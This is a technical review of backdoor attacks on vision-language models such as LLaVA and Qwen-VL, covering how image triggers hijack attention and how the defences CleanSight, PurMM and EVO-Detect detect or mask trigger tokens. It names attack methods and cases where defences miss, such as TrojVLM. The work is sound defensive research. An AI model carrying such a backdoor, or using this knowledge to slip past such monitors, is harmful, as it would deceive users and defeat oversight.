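A single method can defend against both adversarial perturbations and backdoors. On CIFAR-100, Sancdifi reduced the success rate of PGD, a standard adversarial attack, to 0% and that of BadNet, a backdoor attack, to 1%. It added 300 steps of noise to the pixels that mattered most to the classifier, and clean accuracy fell by 18 points in the PGD test and 10 in the BadNet test.

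## What do attention and masking experiments reveal about the trigger's effect?

Image cleaning left most VLM backdoors working, so researchers have studied the language model's attention to visual tokens. They measure how this attention changes when the image contains a trigger, and they alter it to see whether the backdoor still works. These experiments show that the backdoor depends on strong attention to certain visual tokens, but not yet how those tokens produce the attacker's answer.

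### Flattening attention

In the experiment where pixel transformations weakened a backdoor in CLIP but hardly affected one in LLaVA, Zhang and colleagues also tried leaving the image alone and blending LLaVA's attention over visual tokens with a uniform distribution. If an output token gives weight *α*ⱼ to visual token *j*, and there are *N* visual tokens, a blend of strength λ gives

$$\alpha'_j=(1-\lambda)\,\alpha_j+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\alpha_k$$

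The ASR in LLaVA fell quickly as λ rose. At λ = 1, where every visual token receives the same weight, the backdoor failed completely, even though the trigger's pixels were intact.

Suppose an output token gives 40% of its attention to the image, and half of that goes to four trigger tokens. Full flattening spreads the 40% evenly over LLaVA's 576 visual tokens, so each receives 0.07% and the four trigger tokens together receive 0.28% instead of 20%. The model still receives the trigger, but with about a seventieth of its former weight.

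Flattening also stops the model from concentrating on ordinary objects, and this comparison did not measure whether the correct answer returned.

### Attention stealing

In the middle layers of a VLM, visual tokens normally receive much less attention than text. Zhang and colleagues found that triggers reversed this pattern, sharply increasing attention to the image and reducing attention to the question. They call this attention stealing. In their heat maps, the visual tokens with unusually high attention lay in the trigger region. A patch concentrated the extra attention in a compact cluster, while an overlay spread it over more tokens.

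They measured the shift separately in each attention head, as the ratio of attention on the image to attention on the question:

$$S^{\ell,h}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{image}}\alpha^{\ell,h}_{q,j}}{\sum_{j\in\text{question}}\alpha^{\ell,h}_{q,j}}$$

Here ℓ is the layer, *h* is the head and *q* is the latest token in the sequence. If a head gives 10% of its attention to the image and 20% to the question, the ratio is 0.5. If a trigger changes these shares to 40% and 10%, the ratio rises to 4.

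The ratios separated clean from triggered inputs almost perfectly in most of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers, and most reliably in layers 10 to 24. Averaging the heads first made the separation less reliable, which suggests that some heads react much more strongly than others.

### Where the image and the question merge

Zhang and colleagues explain the importance of the middle layers with an earlier study of clean models by a different team, *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024). That study used attention knock-out, which blocks attention between chosen groups of tokens. Only attention moves information between positions in the sequence, so blocking it between two groups in one layer stops information from passing between them in that layer. If the correct answer then becomes less probable, the model was using that information.

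The method adds a mask *M* to the attention scores before the softmax:

$$M_{i,j}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } j \text{ comes after } i,\ \text{or } i\in\mathbb{T} \text{ and } j\in\mathbb{S}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Token *i* then gives zero weight to token *j* wherever the mask is −∞. The first condition is the usual rule that a token cannot attend to later ones. The second is the knock-out, which stops tokens in the target set 𝕋 from attending to tokens in the source set 𝕊. For example, setting 𝕊 to the visual tokens and 𝕋 to the question tokens tests whether the question absorbs information from the image.

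Zhang, Yadav and colleagues applied this method to four LLaVA models and six kinds of question, using only examples that the models answered correctly. In the lower layers, general information about the whole image moved into the question tokens. In the middle layers, information about the objects relevant to the question moved into the same tokens. The higher layers passed the combined result to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

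The CleanSight paper interprets these results as showing that the image starts to influence the text at about layer 10 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and does so most strongly in layers 12 to 14. It says the earlier layers don't interact with language. This doesn't quite match the original finding that general visual information reaches the question in the lower layers. Layer 10 better fits the start of the second, object-specific stage.

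Knock-out experiments also leave the trigger's route through the model unclear. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) blocked the flow of video and audio information in a clean Qwen2.5-Omni model. Blocking its path to the question tokens in the middle layers greatly reduced performance, while blocking its direct path to the last token changed almost nothing. Yet Zhang and colleagues stopped the backdoor in LLaVA by flattening the direct attention from output tokens to the image. A trigger may therefore rely on a direct route that contributes little to ordinary answers, though the different models and tasks could also explain the contrast. Blocking each route separately in a backdoored model could test this.

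### When the answer changes

Zhang and colleagues also used the logit lens, which estimates what a model would say if it stopped at an earlier layer. A language model normally multiplies its final vector by a matrix *E* to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector *h*ˡ from layer ℓ:

$$p^{\ell}=\mathrm{softmax}(E\,h^{\ell})$$

The researchers tracked the probabilities of "Yes", the correct answer, and "You", the first word of the attacker's phrase. For clean images, the probabilities shifted steadily towards "Yes" from layer 11 onwards. For triggered images, they shifted gradually towards "You" in layers 24 to 32. When CleanSight masked the suspicious visual tokens, the probabilities followed the clean-image pattern again, apart from a small drop at layers 28 and 29 that the researchers could not explain.

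The answer thus changes later than attention does, which is consistent with the model first collecting information from the trigger and then turning it into words. The logit lens alone cannot establish this order, because a layer may contain information that the final matrix cannot yet read. Masking gives firmer evidence, because CleanSight's masks prevent the attacker's output even though they take effect only after layer 12. Any information the trigger has passed to the text tokens by that point is therefore not enough to produce the phrase.

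### Removing visual tokens at random

The effect of masking on the backdoor depends on whether it removes the visual tokens that attract unusual attention, not just on how much of the image is lost. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing attention-guided masking with the random removal of 90% of visual tokens. The ASR stayed at 100% for BadNet and Blended and 98.8% for ISSBA, whereas attention-guided masking brought all three close to zero.

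The result for Blended is easy to understand because about 58 tokens survive, and each can contain part of the overlay. The result for BadNet is more surprising. Its patch is 30 pixels wide, so in the corner of a 336 × 336 image it would touch nine of the 576 visual tokens. Random removal would delete all nine in nearly 40% of images, yet the backdoor fired every time. The patch would touch even fewer tokens if the team added it to larger photographs before resizing them.

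Tokens outside the trigger patch probably carry information about the trigger too. The vision encoder mixes information between image patches before the language model receives them, and visual tokens can also attend to earlier visual tokens in the language model's first layers. Masking only the tokens under the trigger patch would show how far the information has spread, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that test.

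The control is also weak because the two conditions may not remove the same number of tokens. CleanSight's default setting masks any visual token that receives more than 0.01% of the attention in any head. If a head spread 6% of its attention evenly over the image, all 576 tokens would exceed that threshold. Attention-guided masking may therefore have removed more than 90% of the image. However, a threshold ten times higher, which is more selective, also reduced the ASR to nearly zero and kept answers to triggered images about as good as answers to clean ones. General damage to the image is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in ASR.

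### What other groups measured

Rong and colleagues found a similar shift while developing their detector, Trap on Text. They planted a BadNet backdoor in LLaVA using ScienceQA and measured how much of the answer token's attention went to the image:

$$A^{(\ell)}_{\text{img}}=\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{image}}\alpha^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer},t}}{\sum_{t\in\text{image}\,\cup\,\text{text}}\alpha^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer},t}}$$

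Triggered images consistently received a larger share of attention than clean ones. Rong and colleagues conclude that the trigger creates a shortcut from image to answer, which leaves the output largely insensitive to the question.

A bright patch might attract attention in any model, so a good test also shows the triggered images to a clean model. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Equal*, included this control, though they measured the tokens' vectors rather than attention. For each token, they calculated how much its vector changed direction from one layer to the next:

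$$I^{(\ell)}_t=1-\cos\!\left(H^{(\ell)}_t,\,H^{(\ell+1)}_t\right)$$

One study ran 250 pairs of clean and triggered inputs through a backdoored LLaVA-1.5-7B and a clean version. The trigger affected the two models similarly in the shallow and middle layers but differently in the deeper ones. Almost all of that difference was in the visual tokens. The text tokens' contribution was close to zero, partly because the measure divides by the total number of tokens and there are far fewer text tokens than visual ones. With a text trigger in Qwen2.5-VL, the difference appeared in the text tokens instead.

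In their earlier work on Believe Your Eyes (BYE), Rong and colleagues described a different effect, "attention collapse". They looked at how attention is distributed within the image, rather than how much the image receives in total. Their measure was the Shannon entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\log a_t$$

where *a*ₜ is visual token *t*'s share of the attention on the image. Equal attention to 576 tokens gives an entropy of about 6.4, while equal attention to just four gives about 1.4. In certain layers, images with a patch had much lower entropy than clean ones. All the triggers were small patches, although the team varied their position and texture.

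Attention collapse does not appear to be a general property of backdoors. Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, point out that an overlay puts information everywhere in the image, so the model's attention can stay spread out. They measured how well BYE finds poisoned training examples using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. Against Blended overlays, BYE scored at most 16% on each of three models. Against BadNet patches, it scored 97.9% on InternVL2.5 but only 6.7% on LLaVA-NeXT and 25.1% on Qwen3-VL, so even a patch does not reliably produce a collapse in newer models.

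Liu and colleagues instead measured how much the first output token attended to each of three parts of the input: the system instructions (including the special markers that structure the conversation), the image and the user's question. Triggers affected a small number of heads, shifting attention from the system instructions to the image in some and from the image to the system instructions in others. When the team averaged all the heads in each layer, their F1 score for Blended fell from 95–99% to 15–43%, depending on the model.

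Some heads attend less to the image when the trigger is present, which complicates the attention-stealing explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that one group of heads extracts the trigger and the other keeps the output coherent. They also suggest that reduced attention to the system instructions helps the attack bypass safety rules. Their experiments don't establish either explanation, and producing the target phrase, "Backdoor Attack!", doesn't require the model to break a safety rule.

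Separate evidence suggests that a few attention heads account for most of the trigger's effect. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined triggers made of text tokens. In the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention, backdoored models attended much more to trigger tokens than to other tokens, while clean models showed no such difference.

*EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a backdoor changes attention when there is no trigger. It compares suspect models with the official version on 200 clean images, measuring how evenly attention is spread over the visual tokens. The method flagged about 97% of 96 backdoored models and none of 96 models fine-tuned in the same way on clean data, so fine-tuning alone is unlikely to explain the difference. EntropyScan therefore detects a lasting change in the model, whereas the other measurements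 describe its response to a trigger.

The groups also disagree about which layers matter, partly because they measured different things.

| Source | What the team measured | Where the difference was clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, CleanSight | Attention to the image relative to the question, in each head | Layers 10–24 of 32 |
| Rong and colleagues, Trap on Text | The image's share of the answer token's attention | Higher for triggered images throughout |
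| Liu and colleagues, TCAP | Attention to the system instructions, in each head | The deeper layers; TCAP searches the last eight |
| Wei and colleagues | Changes in token vectors between layers | The deeper layers |
| Ge and colleagues, EntropyScan | Spread of attention over clean images | The first layer, in 80 of 96 backdoored models |

The evidence for TCAP's focus on deep layers is uneven. When the method uses every layer against Blended on LLaVA-NeXT, its F1 score is 31.9% in one test but 89.9% in another, apparently in the same setting. In text-only models, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) located the representation of language-switching triggers in earlier layers, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. Those triggers were words introduced during pre-training, so they may work differently from image triggers added by fine-tuning.

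### The TrojVLM exception

CleanSight's masking was slightly less effective against TrojVLM than against the other five attacks. TrojVLM's ASR was 3.1% on VQAv2 and 4.7% on both OKVQA and Flickr8k, but zero on COCO. For the other attacks, the ASR did not exceed 2.7% on any of these datasets.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that TrojVLM shifts attention only mildly. Its training includes a term that preserves the meaning of the original answer, so the model must still use the image and the question while inserting the attacker's phrase. If so, the trigger tokens would stand out less, and masking would miss some of them.

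The conjecture is plausible because TrojVLM and BadNet both use patches, so the kind of trigger cannot easily explain the difference between them. But VLOOD also uses a patch and inserts its phrase in the same way, and its ASR after masking was at most 2.2%. Preserving the answer's meaning may therefore not be the whole explanation. Training TrojVLM with and without the term meant to preserve meaning, and comparing the attention shifts, would test the conjecture directly.

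### Does attention stealing cause the backdoor?

Measurements alone cannot establish whether the shift in attention causes the attacker's output or is a side effect of something else the trigger does. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) used knock-outs to address the same problem in clean models, because observation had not provided direct causal evidence.

Zhang and colleagues argue from their masking results that attention stealing is a cause of the backdoor behaviour. The interventions support part of this claim, because reducing attention to the suspicious tokens stops the backdoor, while removing random tokens does not. Strong attention to the suspicious tokens after layer 12 therefore appears necessary for the attack.

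The experiments don't show that the attack works by drawing attention away from the text. Masking a trigger token both removes its influence and returns attention to the question, so it cannot separate the two effects. Flattening separates them better because, from its description, it appears to keep the image's total share of attention the same in each layer. If so, it doesn't directly return attention to the question, yet the backdoor still disappears, which suggests that the information in the trigger tokens matters more than the lost attention to the text. A direct test would restore attention to the question while leaving attention to the trigger tokens unchanged.

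High attention is also not sufficient, because attending strongly to an ordinary object does not make a model write "You have been hacked lol". Since the backdoor in the main CleanSight experiments is only in the connector, the connector must convert the trigger into vectors that lead an unmodified language model to write the phrase. Attention controls how heavily the model weights those vectors, but their content must determine what it writes.

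*Under the Skin* (2026) proposes that a backdoor fires because of what the trigger's vectors encode, regardless of their position in the sequence or whether they came from an image or text. This is compatible with the attention results, since a token's vector also determines how much attention it attracts. It is still unclear how the connector encodes a whole phrase in a few visual tokens, and whether the same features of the vectors both attract attention and specify the answer.

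## How do defences suppress trigger tokens while the model runs?

If a backdoor depends on strong attention to certain visual tokens, a defender can look for those tokens and stop the model from using them. CleanSight and PurMM do this without changing the weights. CleanSight first decides whether an input looks triggered and, if so, blocks tokens in the later layers. PurMM deletes high-attention tokens from every image and runs the model a second time. EVO-Detect also tracks attention, over several generated tokens, but it screens fine-tuning data and does not protect a running model.

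### How CleanSight recognises a triggered input

CleanSight measures attention stealing in each head with the ratio defined earlier, attention on the image divided by attention on the question. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it takes this measurement in layers 10 to 12. For other models, Zhang and colleagues recommend a knock-out test on a small validation set to find the first layer where the image's influence on the text rises sharply. The defender then uses two to four consecutive layers, starting there.

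Before the model goes into use, the defender runs 200 clean examples through it and records the ratio in every head. These examples give each head *h* a mean μ*ₕ* and a standard deviation σ*ₕ*. When a new input arrives with ratios *s*ₕ, CleanSight computes its distance from the clean examples:

$$d(s)=\sqrt{\sum_{h}\left(\frac{s_h-\mu_h}{\sigma_h}\right)^{2}}$$

Zhang and colleagues call this a whitened distance. Dividing by σ*ₕ* puts all heads on the same scale, so a head whose ratio normally varies a lot needs a larger change to look suspicious.

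In a made-up example, two heads have clean means of 0.5 and 0.8 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. A suspicious input has ratios of 1.5 and 2.0. The first head's ratio is (1.5 − 0.5)/0.1 = 10 standard deviations above its mean, and the second's is (2.0 − 0.8)/0.2 = 6 above. The distance is √(10² + 6²), or about 11.7. An ordinary input with ratios of 0.55 and 0.9 has a distance of about 0.7. In the suspicious input, the second head's ratio rose by more, but the first head contributes more to the distance because its ratio normally varies less.

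CleanSight flags an input if its distance exceeds a threshold set by a parameter γ, which defaults to 0.99. This value is almost certainly a quantile of the clean distances, not a distance. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads in each layer, and the distance sums a term for each, so even a typical clean input has a distance of about √32, or 5.7. With the threshold at the 0.99 quantile, only about two of the 200 clean examples exceed it.

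The false-alarm rate on clean inputs should then be about 1%, but the measured rates on VQAv2 were 4% for the BadNet model, 5% for Blended and 2% for ISSBA. The threshold can't be very precise because it depends on the few most unusual examples out of 200.

### How CleanSight blocks the tokens

If CleanSight does not flag an input, the model continues as usual. If it does, CleanSight collects every visual token that receives more than a share τ of the attention in at least one head:

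$$\mathcal P=\bigcup_{h}\left\{\,j\in\text{image}:\ \alpha^{h}_{q,j}>\tau\,\right\}$$

Here *q* is again the latest token in the sequence, and α is the attention weight it gives to visual token *j*. The union matters because triggers affect some heads much more than others. For example, if τ is 0.01% and a visual token receives 0.002% of the attention in one head and 0.5% in another, CleanSight masks the token because its weight in the second head exceeds τ.

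CleanSight then adds a large negative bias to the attention scores of these tokens in the later layers:

$$\text{score}_{i,j}\leftarrow \text{score}_{i,j}+b_j,\qquad b_j=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } j\in\mathcal P\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Masking a token reduces the attention to it to practically zero, as in the knock-out experiments. The token stays in the sequence, so the positions of the other tokens don't change.

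A model can lose many visual tokens and still answer sensibly because the text tokens already contain some information about the scene by layer 12. The mask does not remove that information.

### CleanSight's main results

Zhang and colleagues tested CleanSight against the six standard attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B with backdoors in the connector, using VQAv2, OKVQA, COCO and Flickr8k. Without a defence, the ASR was above 92% in every case. Each cell in the table shows the ASR with CleanSight, in per cent, followed by the change in the clean score (accuracy or CIDEr).

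| Dataset | BadNet | Blended | ISSBA | WaNet | TrojVLM | VLOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0; −0.3 | 0; +1.3 | 0; −2.5 | 0; 0.0 | 3.1; −2.9 | 0; +11.3 |
| OKVQA | 0; −4.2 | 2.7; +0.3 | 0; +0.4 | 0; −6.1 | 4.7; −4.0 | 0; −13.3 |
| COCO | 0; −2.4 | 0; −1.4 | 0; −0.5 | 0.4; 0.0 | 0; −2.3 | 0.4; −1.5 |
| Flickr8k | 1.6; −2.1 | 2.3; −2.5 | 0; −4.6 | 0; −5.7 | 4.7; −8.6 | 2.2; −18.3 |

The attack success rate (ASR) was zero in 15 of the 24 cases and below 5% in all of them, whereas image cleaning left most of these backdoors working. Most of the ASRs in the comparison are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test used about 256 images. If so, a result of zero could still mean a true rate of up to about 1%.

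Zhang and colleagues describe the clean scores as almost identical to those of the undefended model. That is accurate for COCO and most of VQAv2, but less so elsewhere. The two largest changes on the question-answering sets, both for VLOOD, are +11.3 on VQAv2 and −13.3 on OKVQA. These may come from a mistake in the table, which lists undefended scores of 53.7 on VQAv2 and 66.5 on OKVQA. If those two scores were swapped, the changes would be only −1.6 and −0.4, similar to those for the other attacks.

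This would not explain the drop in CIDEr on Flickr8k, from 104.2 to 85.9 for VLOOD and from 104.0 to 95.5 for TrojVLM. A detector that raises false alarms on 5% of clean images should barely change the average, since the model's output for the other 95% stays the same. The detector may therefore have flagged many more clean images on Flickr8k. The published false alarm rates cover only VQAv2 and only BadNet, Blended and ISSBA, so they don't show whether it did.

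### What each part of CleanSight contributes

CleanSight needs both its detector and its targeted choice of which visual tokens to remove. Removing tokens at random left the backdoors working, and pruning every input without the detector lowered clean VQAv2 scores by 9 to 14 points, depending on the attack.

The detector is not very sensitive to its settings. Its AUROC was close to 1 for every attack in the middle layers, and combining several layers made it even more reliable. Raising γ reduced false alarms, and the detector still caught nearly 100% of triggered inputs. With about ten clean examples instead of 200, the false alarm rate stayed below roughly 20%. That is high for a system in regular use, but a defender with very little trusted data can still detect the trigger.

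The paper gives two values for the pruning threshold τ. The main experiments used τ = 0.0001 (0.01% of the attention), but the ablation study concludes that τ = 0.001 (0.1%) gives an excellent balance. These values produce quite different masks. Suppose a head gives 20% of its attention to the image. Each of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens then receives about 0.035% on average, which is above the smaller threshold. The smaller threshold would therefore remove most of the image from the later layers, while the larger one would remove only tokens with at least about three times the average attention.

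In the ablation, Zhang and colleagues assumed a perfect detector and varied τ. As they lowered τ to about 0.001, the ASR fell nearly to zero and the answers to triggered images improved, because the masks removed more of the trigger. The Blended attack needed a slightly lower threshold than the other attacks because its overlay spreads attention over more tokens. Below 0.001, poisoned utility declined slightly as the masks began to remove useful tokens.

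Zhang and colleagues describe this decline as minimal and suggest that the model has already taken in the clean visual tokens in its early layers. The test without a detector partly supports this explanation. With the default τ, all three models scored between 52 and 55 on VQAv2 when CleanSight pruned every input. But the same test shows that pruning can lower the score by 9 points or more when there is no trigger. The main results give only the ASR and clean utility, so the evidence that the model recovers correct answers comes mostly from the ablation. That evidence is strongest for the larger threshold, which the main experiments did not use.

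The ISSBA results also contain a small inconsistency. On VQAv2, the full method's ASR is 0% in the main comparison but 3.1% in the ablation, with the same clean score in both. The 3.1% may be a copying error, since it is also the TrojVLM figure. The discrepancy does not change the overall result.

### Fewer poisoned examples and other models

Poisoning half of the fine-tuning data makes a backdoor unusually strong, and a weaker one might affect attention less. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the VQAv2 tests with a smaller share of the data poisoned. The table gives the ASR in per cent before and after CleanSight.

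| Share of data poisoned | BadNet | Blended | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 98.8 → 0 |
| 10% | 98.8 → 0 | 92.6 → 0 | 37.1 → 0.03 |
| 1% | 100 → 0 | 87.5 → 2.7 | 57.0 → 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 3,000 examples, a 1% poisoning rate means 30 poisoned images, which was enough for BadNet to work every time. Three images were too few for any of the attacks. At 1%, the detector caught 97% of Blended inputs. If the remaining 3% succeeded at the usual rate of 87.5%, the ASR would be 2.6%, almost exactly the measured figure. So the detector probably missed the attacks that got through, and the mask worked on nearly every input it was applied to.

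CleanSight also reduced the ASR to zero for BadNet, Blended and ISSBA on LLaVA-1.5-13B, InstructBLIP and Qwen2-VL. The clean scores barely changed on LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP but fell by 2 to 6 points on Qwen2-VL.

The results were slightly worse on LLaVA-1.5-7B when the attacker used LoRA instead of training the connector. The ASR was 5.1% for BadNet and 3.0% for ISSBA, and clean scores fell by 2 to 5 points. This may be because LoRA can change both how the language model handles a trigger and what the connector passes to it, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

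On Qwen3-VL, CleanSight reduced the ASR from 100% to zero for the same three attacks at all four sizes tested (2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters). The clean score fell by at most 2.6 points, for ISSBA on the 32B model, and most changes were within one point. Qwen3-VL is a useful test because its merged patches and the extra image features in its early layers could have interfered with the defence. CleanSight's mask acts after those layers, so it should also block whatever they added to a suspicious token.

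### How PurMM finds trigger tokens without clean data

CleanSight needs clean examples to define normal attention. In *PurMM*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) avoid this need by comparing the visual tokens of a single image with each other. They call the trigger's effect attention hijacking and found that it varies with layer depth. Attention is spread broadly over the image in the shallow layers, whether or not there is a trigger, but concentrates on the trigger in the deeper layers.

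PurMM first runs the model on the image and question and averages the attention in each layer over all heads. It then computes how much attention each visual token receives from the tokens that can see it:

$$v^{(\ell)}_j=\frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T}\bar A^{(\ell)}_{i,j}$$

Here *T* is the sequence length and *Ā* is the averaged attention in layer ℓ. Dividing by the number of tokens from position *j* onwards stops early visual tokens from having an advantage.

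In each layer, PurMM then sorts the visual tokens into clusters by these averages and marks the cluster with the highest mean as suspicious. By default, it uses K-means, which groups nearby values, to create two clusters. Suppose five tokens receive 0.10%, 0.12%, 0.09%, 0.60% and 0.70% of the attention. K-means puts the last two in the upper cluster, so PurMM marks them.

Combining the marked tokens from every layer gives too many candidates, because shallow layers often attend to ordinary parts of the scene. PurMM therefore keeps a candidate only if it lies within a 3 × 3 square of tokens centred on a token marked in the deeper half of the model. This rule keeps every token marked in the deeper half and discards tokens marked only in shallow layers, unless they are next to a deep-layer token.

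Finally, PurMM sets the vectors of the remaining candidates to zero and runs the model again on the edited image tokens. The user sees only the second answer. Unlike CleanSight's masking, zeroing a vector still lets the model attend to the token's position, but the token no longer contains the image features that the connector put there.

PurMM does not check whether an image is clean. K-means always produces an upper cluster, even when the tokens receive similar amounts of attention, so PurMM removes something from every image. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this discards some useful information and slightly lowers performance on clean inputs.

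### PurMM's results

Jiang and colleagues tested PurMM on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. They added the backdoors through LoRA, with 10% of the data poisoned. The trigger was a black square in the centre of the image, with sides one sixteenth as long as the image's, and the target output was "I can't answer your question!" The scores are accuracy for ScienceQA and IconQA, and CIDEr for Flickr30k.

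| Model and dataset | ASR, undefended → PurMM | Clean score, undefended → PurMM |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 99.6 → 0.8 | 87.3 → 84.6 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 84.4 → 4.0 | 82.3 → 80.1 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 83.0 → 5.4 | 71.2 → 66.2 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.5 → 8.5 | 97.9 → 90.3 |
| InternVL, IconQA | 93.1 → 31.5 | 97.2 → 93.9 |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 85.5 → 27.3 | 47.8 → 46.2 |

On LLaVA, PurMM also restored most of the correct answers. Accuracy on triggered ScienceQA images rose from 0.4% to 83.9%, close to the 84.6% on clean images with the same defence. On IconQA it rose from 11.1% to 72.6%, and on Flickr30k the CIDEr score rose from 11.2 to 65.4. These results are more direct evidence of recovery than CleanSight's main tables.

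The filter contributes substantially to this recovery. Without it, the CIDEr score on triggered Flickr30k images was 47.5 instead of 65.4, and accuracy on triggered ScienceQA images was 75.8% instead of 83.9%. The clustering method mattered less, as two alternatives to K-means gave similar results. The largest difference was about 6 points, on triggered ScienceQA images.

PurMM was much weaker on InternVL, where nearly a third of attacks on IconQA still succeeded. On InternVL with Flickr30k, DiffPure had a lower attack success rate than PurMM (22.4% versus 27.3%), although Jiang and colleagues say that PurMM achieves the lowest rate in all settings. But DiffPure lowered the clean score much more, from 47.8 to 35.1.

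The spatial filter may partly explain the difference between the models. It treats the visual tokens as a single square grid, which matches LLaVA's 24 × 24 tokens. InternVL uses dynamic input resolution, so its tokens may not form such a grid, and tokens that the filter treats as neighbours could come from different parts of the picture. The paper's main text contains no analysis of this difference.

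The tests also varied the trigger and the share of poisoned data for LLaVA on ScienceQA. After PurMM, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 3% with 5%, 10% or 15% of the data poisoned. A logo trigger was harder to remove than a black square, with an ASR of 5.8%, and clean accuracy fell to 78.1%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the logo blending into the rest of the image.

These triggers were all local. Jiang and colleagues chose them because small patterns are easy to insert and can appear on physical objects, but PurMM also relies on the trigger being small. An overlay such as Blended affects every token, so PurMM has no obvious small group of tokens to remove. There is stronger evidence for CleanSight on non-local triggers, since Zhang and colleagues tested it against overlays and warping.

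SparseVLM also reduces the number of visual tokens, but its purpose is to make models faster. It left the attack success rate (ASR) on LLaVA with ScienceQA at 96.8%. Token reduction for speed is designed to keep the tokens that matter most to the model, and in a backdoored model those include the trigger.

### How the two methods compare

CleanSight and PurMM start from the same observation but make different choices about how to use it.

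| | CleanSight | PurMM |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted data | 200 clean examples by default | None |
| Attention heads | Examined separately | Averaged |
| Which inputs it alters | Only those it flags | All |
| What it does to a token | Blocks attention to it in later layers | Sets its vector to zero before the first layer |
| Generating the answer | Masks tokens partway through the model | Runs the model a second time |

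Averaging attention across heads can hide a trigger that affects only a few of them. If one head out of 32 raises a token's attention from 0.1% to 20% and the rest stay at 0.1%, the average rises only to about 0.7%. That head alone would stand out in CleanSight's distance.

Zeroing tokens before the first layer stops the trigger from passing information to other tokens inside the language model. This method is less suited to Qwen3-VL because it receives extra image features in its early layers. Jiang and colleagues did not test Qwen3-VL.

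Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two defences in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, using the official code and default settings. Both defences reduced the ASR for BadNet to 0%. Against TrojVLM, PurMM left an ASR of 50.0% and CleanSight left 11.7%, more than twice the highest figure for TrojVLM in CleanSight's own tests. Yang, Zhou and colleagues propose a competing method, but some of them also worked on CleanSight, so they had little reason to make it look bad. They attribute the result to TrojVLM inserting the target phrase at a random point in an otherwise normal caption, which makes the anomaly harder to detect.

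The code may also not exactly match PurMM's published description. Its default settings include a limit of eight on the "most frequent" tokens, which does not appear in PurMM's main equations. If that limit reduces the number of tokens removed, it could affect how much of the trigger survives.

Both defences leave the backdoor in the weights, so they have to run on every query. The alternative is to repair the connector once. Yang, Zhou and colleagues do this by removing the parts of the weight change that differ most from ordinary fine-tuning. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) resets the most fragile channels to their original values.

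### Following attention over several tokens

A detector that reads attention only at the first output token may miss attacks such as TrojVLM. If the attacker's phrase appears partway through a reply, the trigger may have little effect at that first token. EVO-Detect, which Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Static Cues*, follows the model over the first five output tokens.

Unlike CleanSight and PurMM, EVO-Detect filters training data. The defender has a suspect fine-tuning set and a model trained on it, and runs each training example through the model to see whether the model behaves abnormally. EVO-Detect discards suspicious examples, and the defender trains a new model on the rest. EVO-Detect is relevant here because it tests whether a sequence of readings contains more evidence than a single one.

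At each step *t*, EVO-Detect records three properties of the attention in the model's last layer, averaged over heads: the share that goes to the image, how evenly the attention is spread, and how similar it is to the attention at the previous step. Together, these make up EVO-Detect's "attention flow".

It also measures how much each half of the input affects the next word, which it calls the logits flow. EVO-Detect obtains the model's next-word probabilities three times: with the full input, with only the text and with only the image. It then compares them using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

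$$\ell^{\text{txt}}_t=\mathrm{JS}\!\left(p^{\text{full}}_t,\,p^{\text{txt}}_t\right),\qquad \ell^{\text{img}}_t=\mathrm{JS}\!\left(p^{\text{full}}_t,\,p^{\text{img}}_t\right),\qquad g_t=\ell^{\text{img}}_t-\ell^{\text{txt}}_t$$

Suppose an image trigger makes the model write the attacker's phrase whatever the question is. Removing the question changes little, so ℓ^img is close to zero. Removing the image also removes the trigger and changes the output completely, so ℓ^txt is large and the gap *g* is strongly negative. A text trigger makes the gap positive. A normal answer usually needs both the image and the question, so its gap should be closer to zero.

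EVO-Detect compares each of these sequences with the median sequence for 64 clean examples. For a measurement φ over *n* steps, the abnormality is the average difference:

$$d_\phi(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|\phi_t(x)-\bar\phi_t\right|$$

A noisy or difficult photograph can produce odd attention without being poisoned, so EVO-Detect takes the same measurements on harmless but unusual control examples. It ignores any abnormality below the 90th percentile of the controls, and divides any excess over that level by the level itself. If the control level is 0.2, for example, a value of 0.15 adds nothing to the suspicion score, 0.25 adds 0.25 and 0.8 adds 3. These illustrative figures leave out a safety margin and a cap. The final score averages all the measurements, with equal weight for attention and for word probabilities.

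Huang and colleagues varied the number of output tokens on Qwen3-VL with ScienceQA. The table gives the F1 score for finding poisoned examples and the attack success rate (ASR) of the retrained model, both in per cent. A dual trigger has one part in the image and one in the text, and works only when both are present.

| Trigger | 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | F1 24.6, ASR 85.8 | F1 42.7, ASR 72.2 | F1 96.6, ASR 2.0 | F1 92.1, ASR 1.0 |
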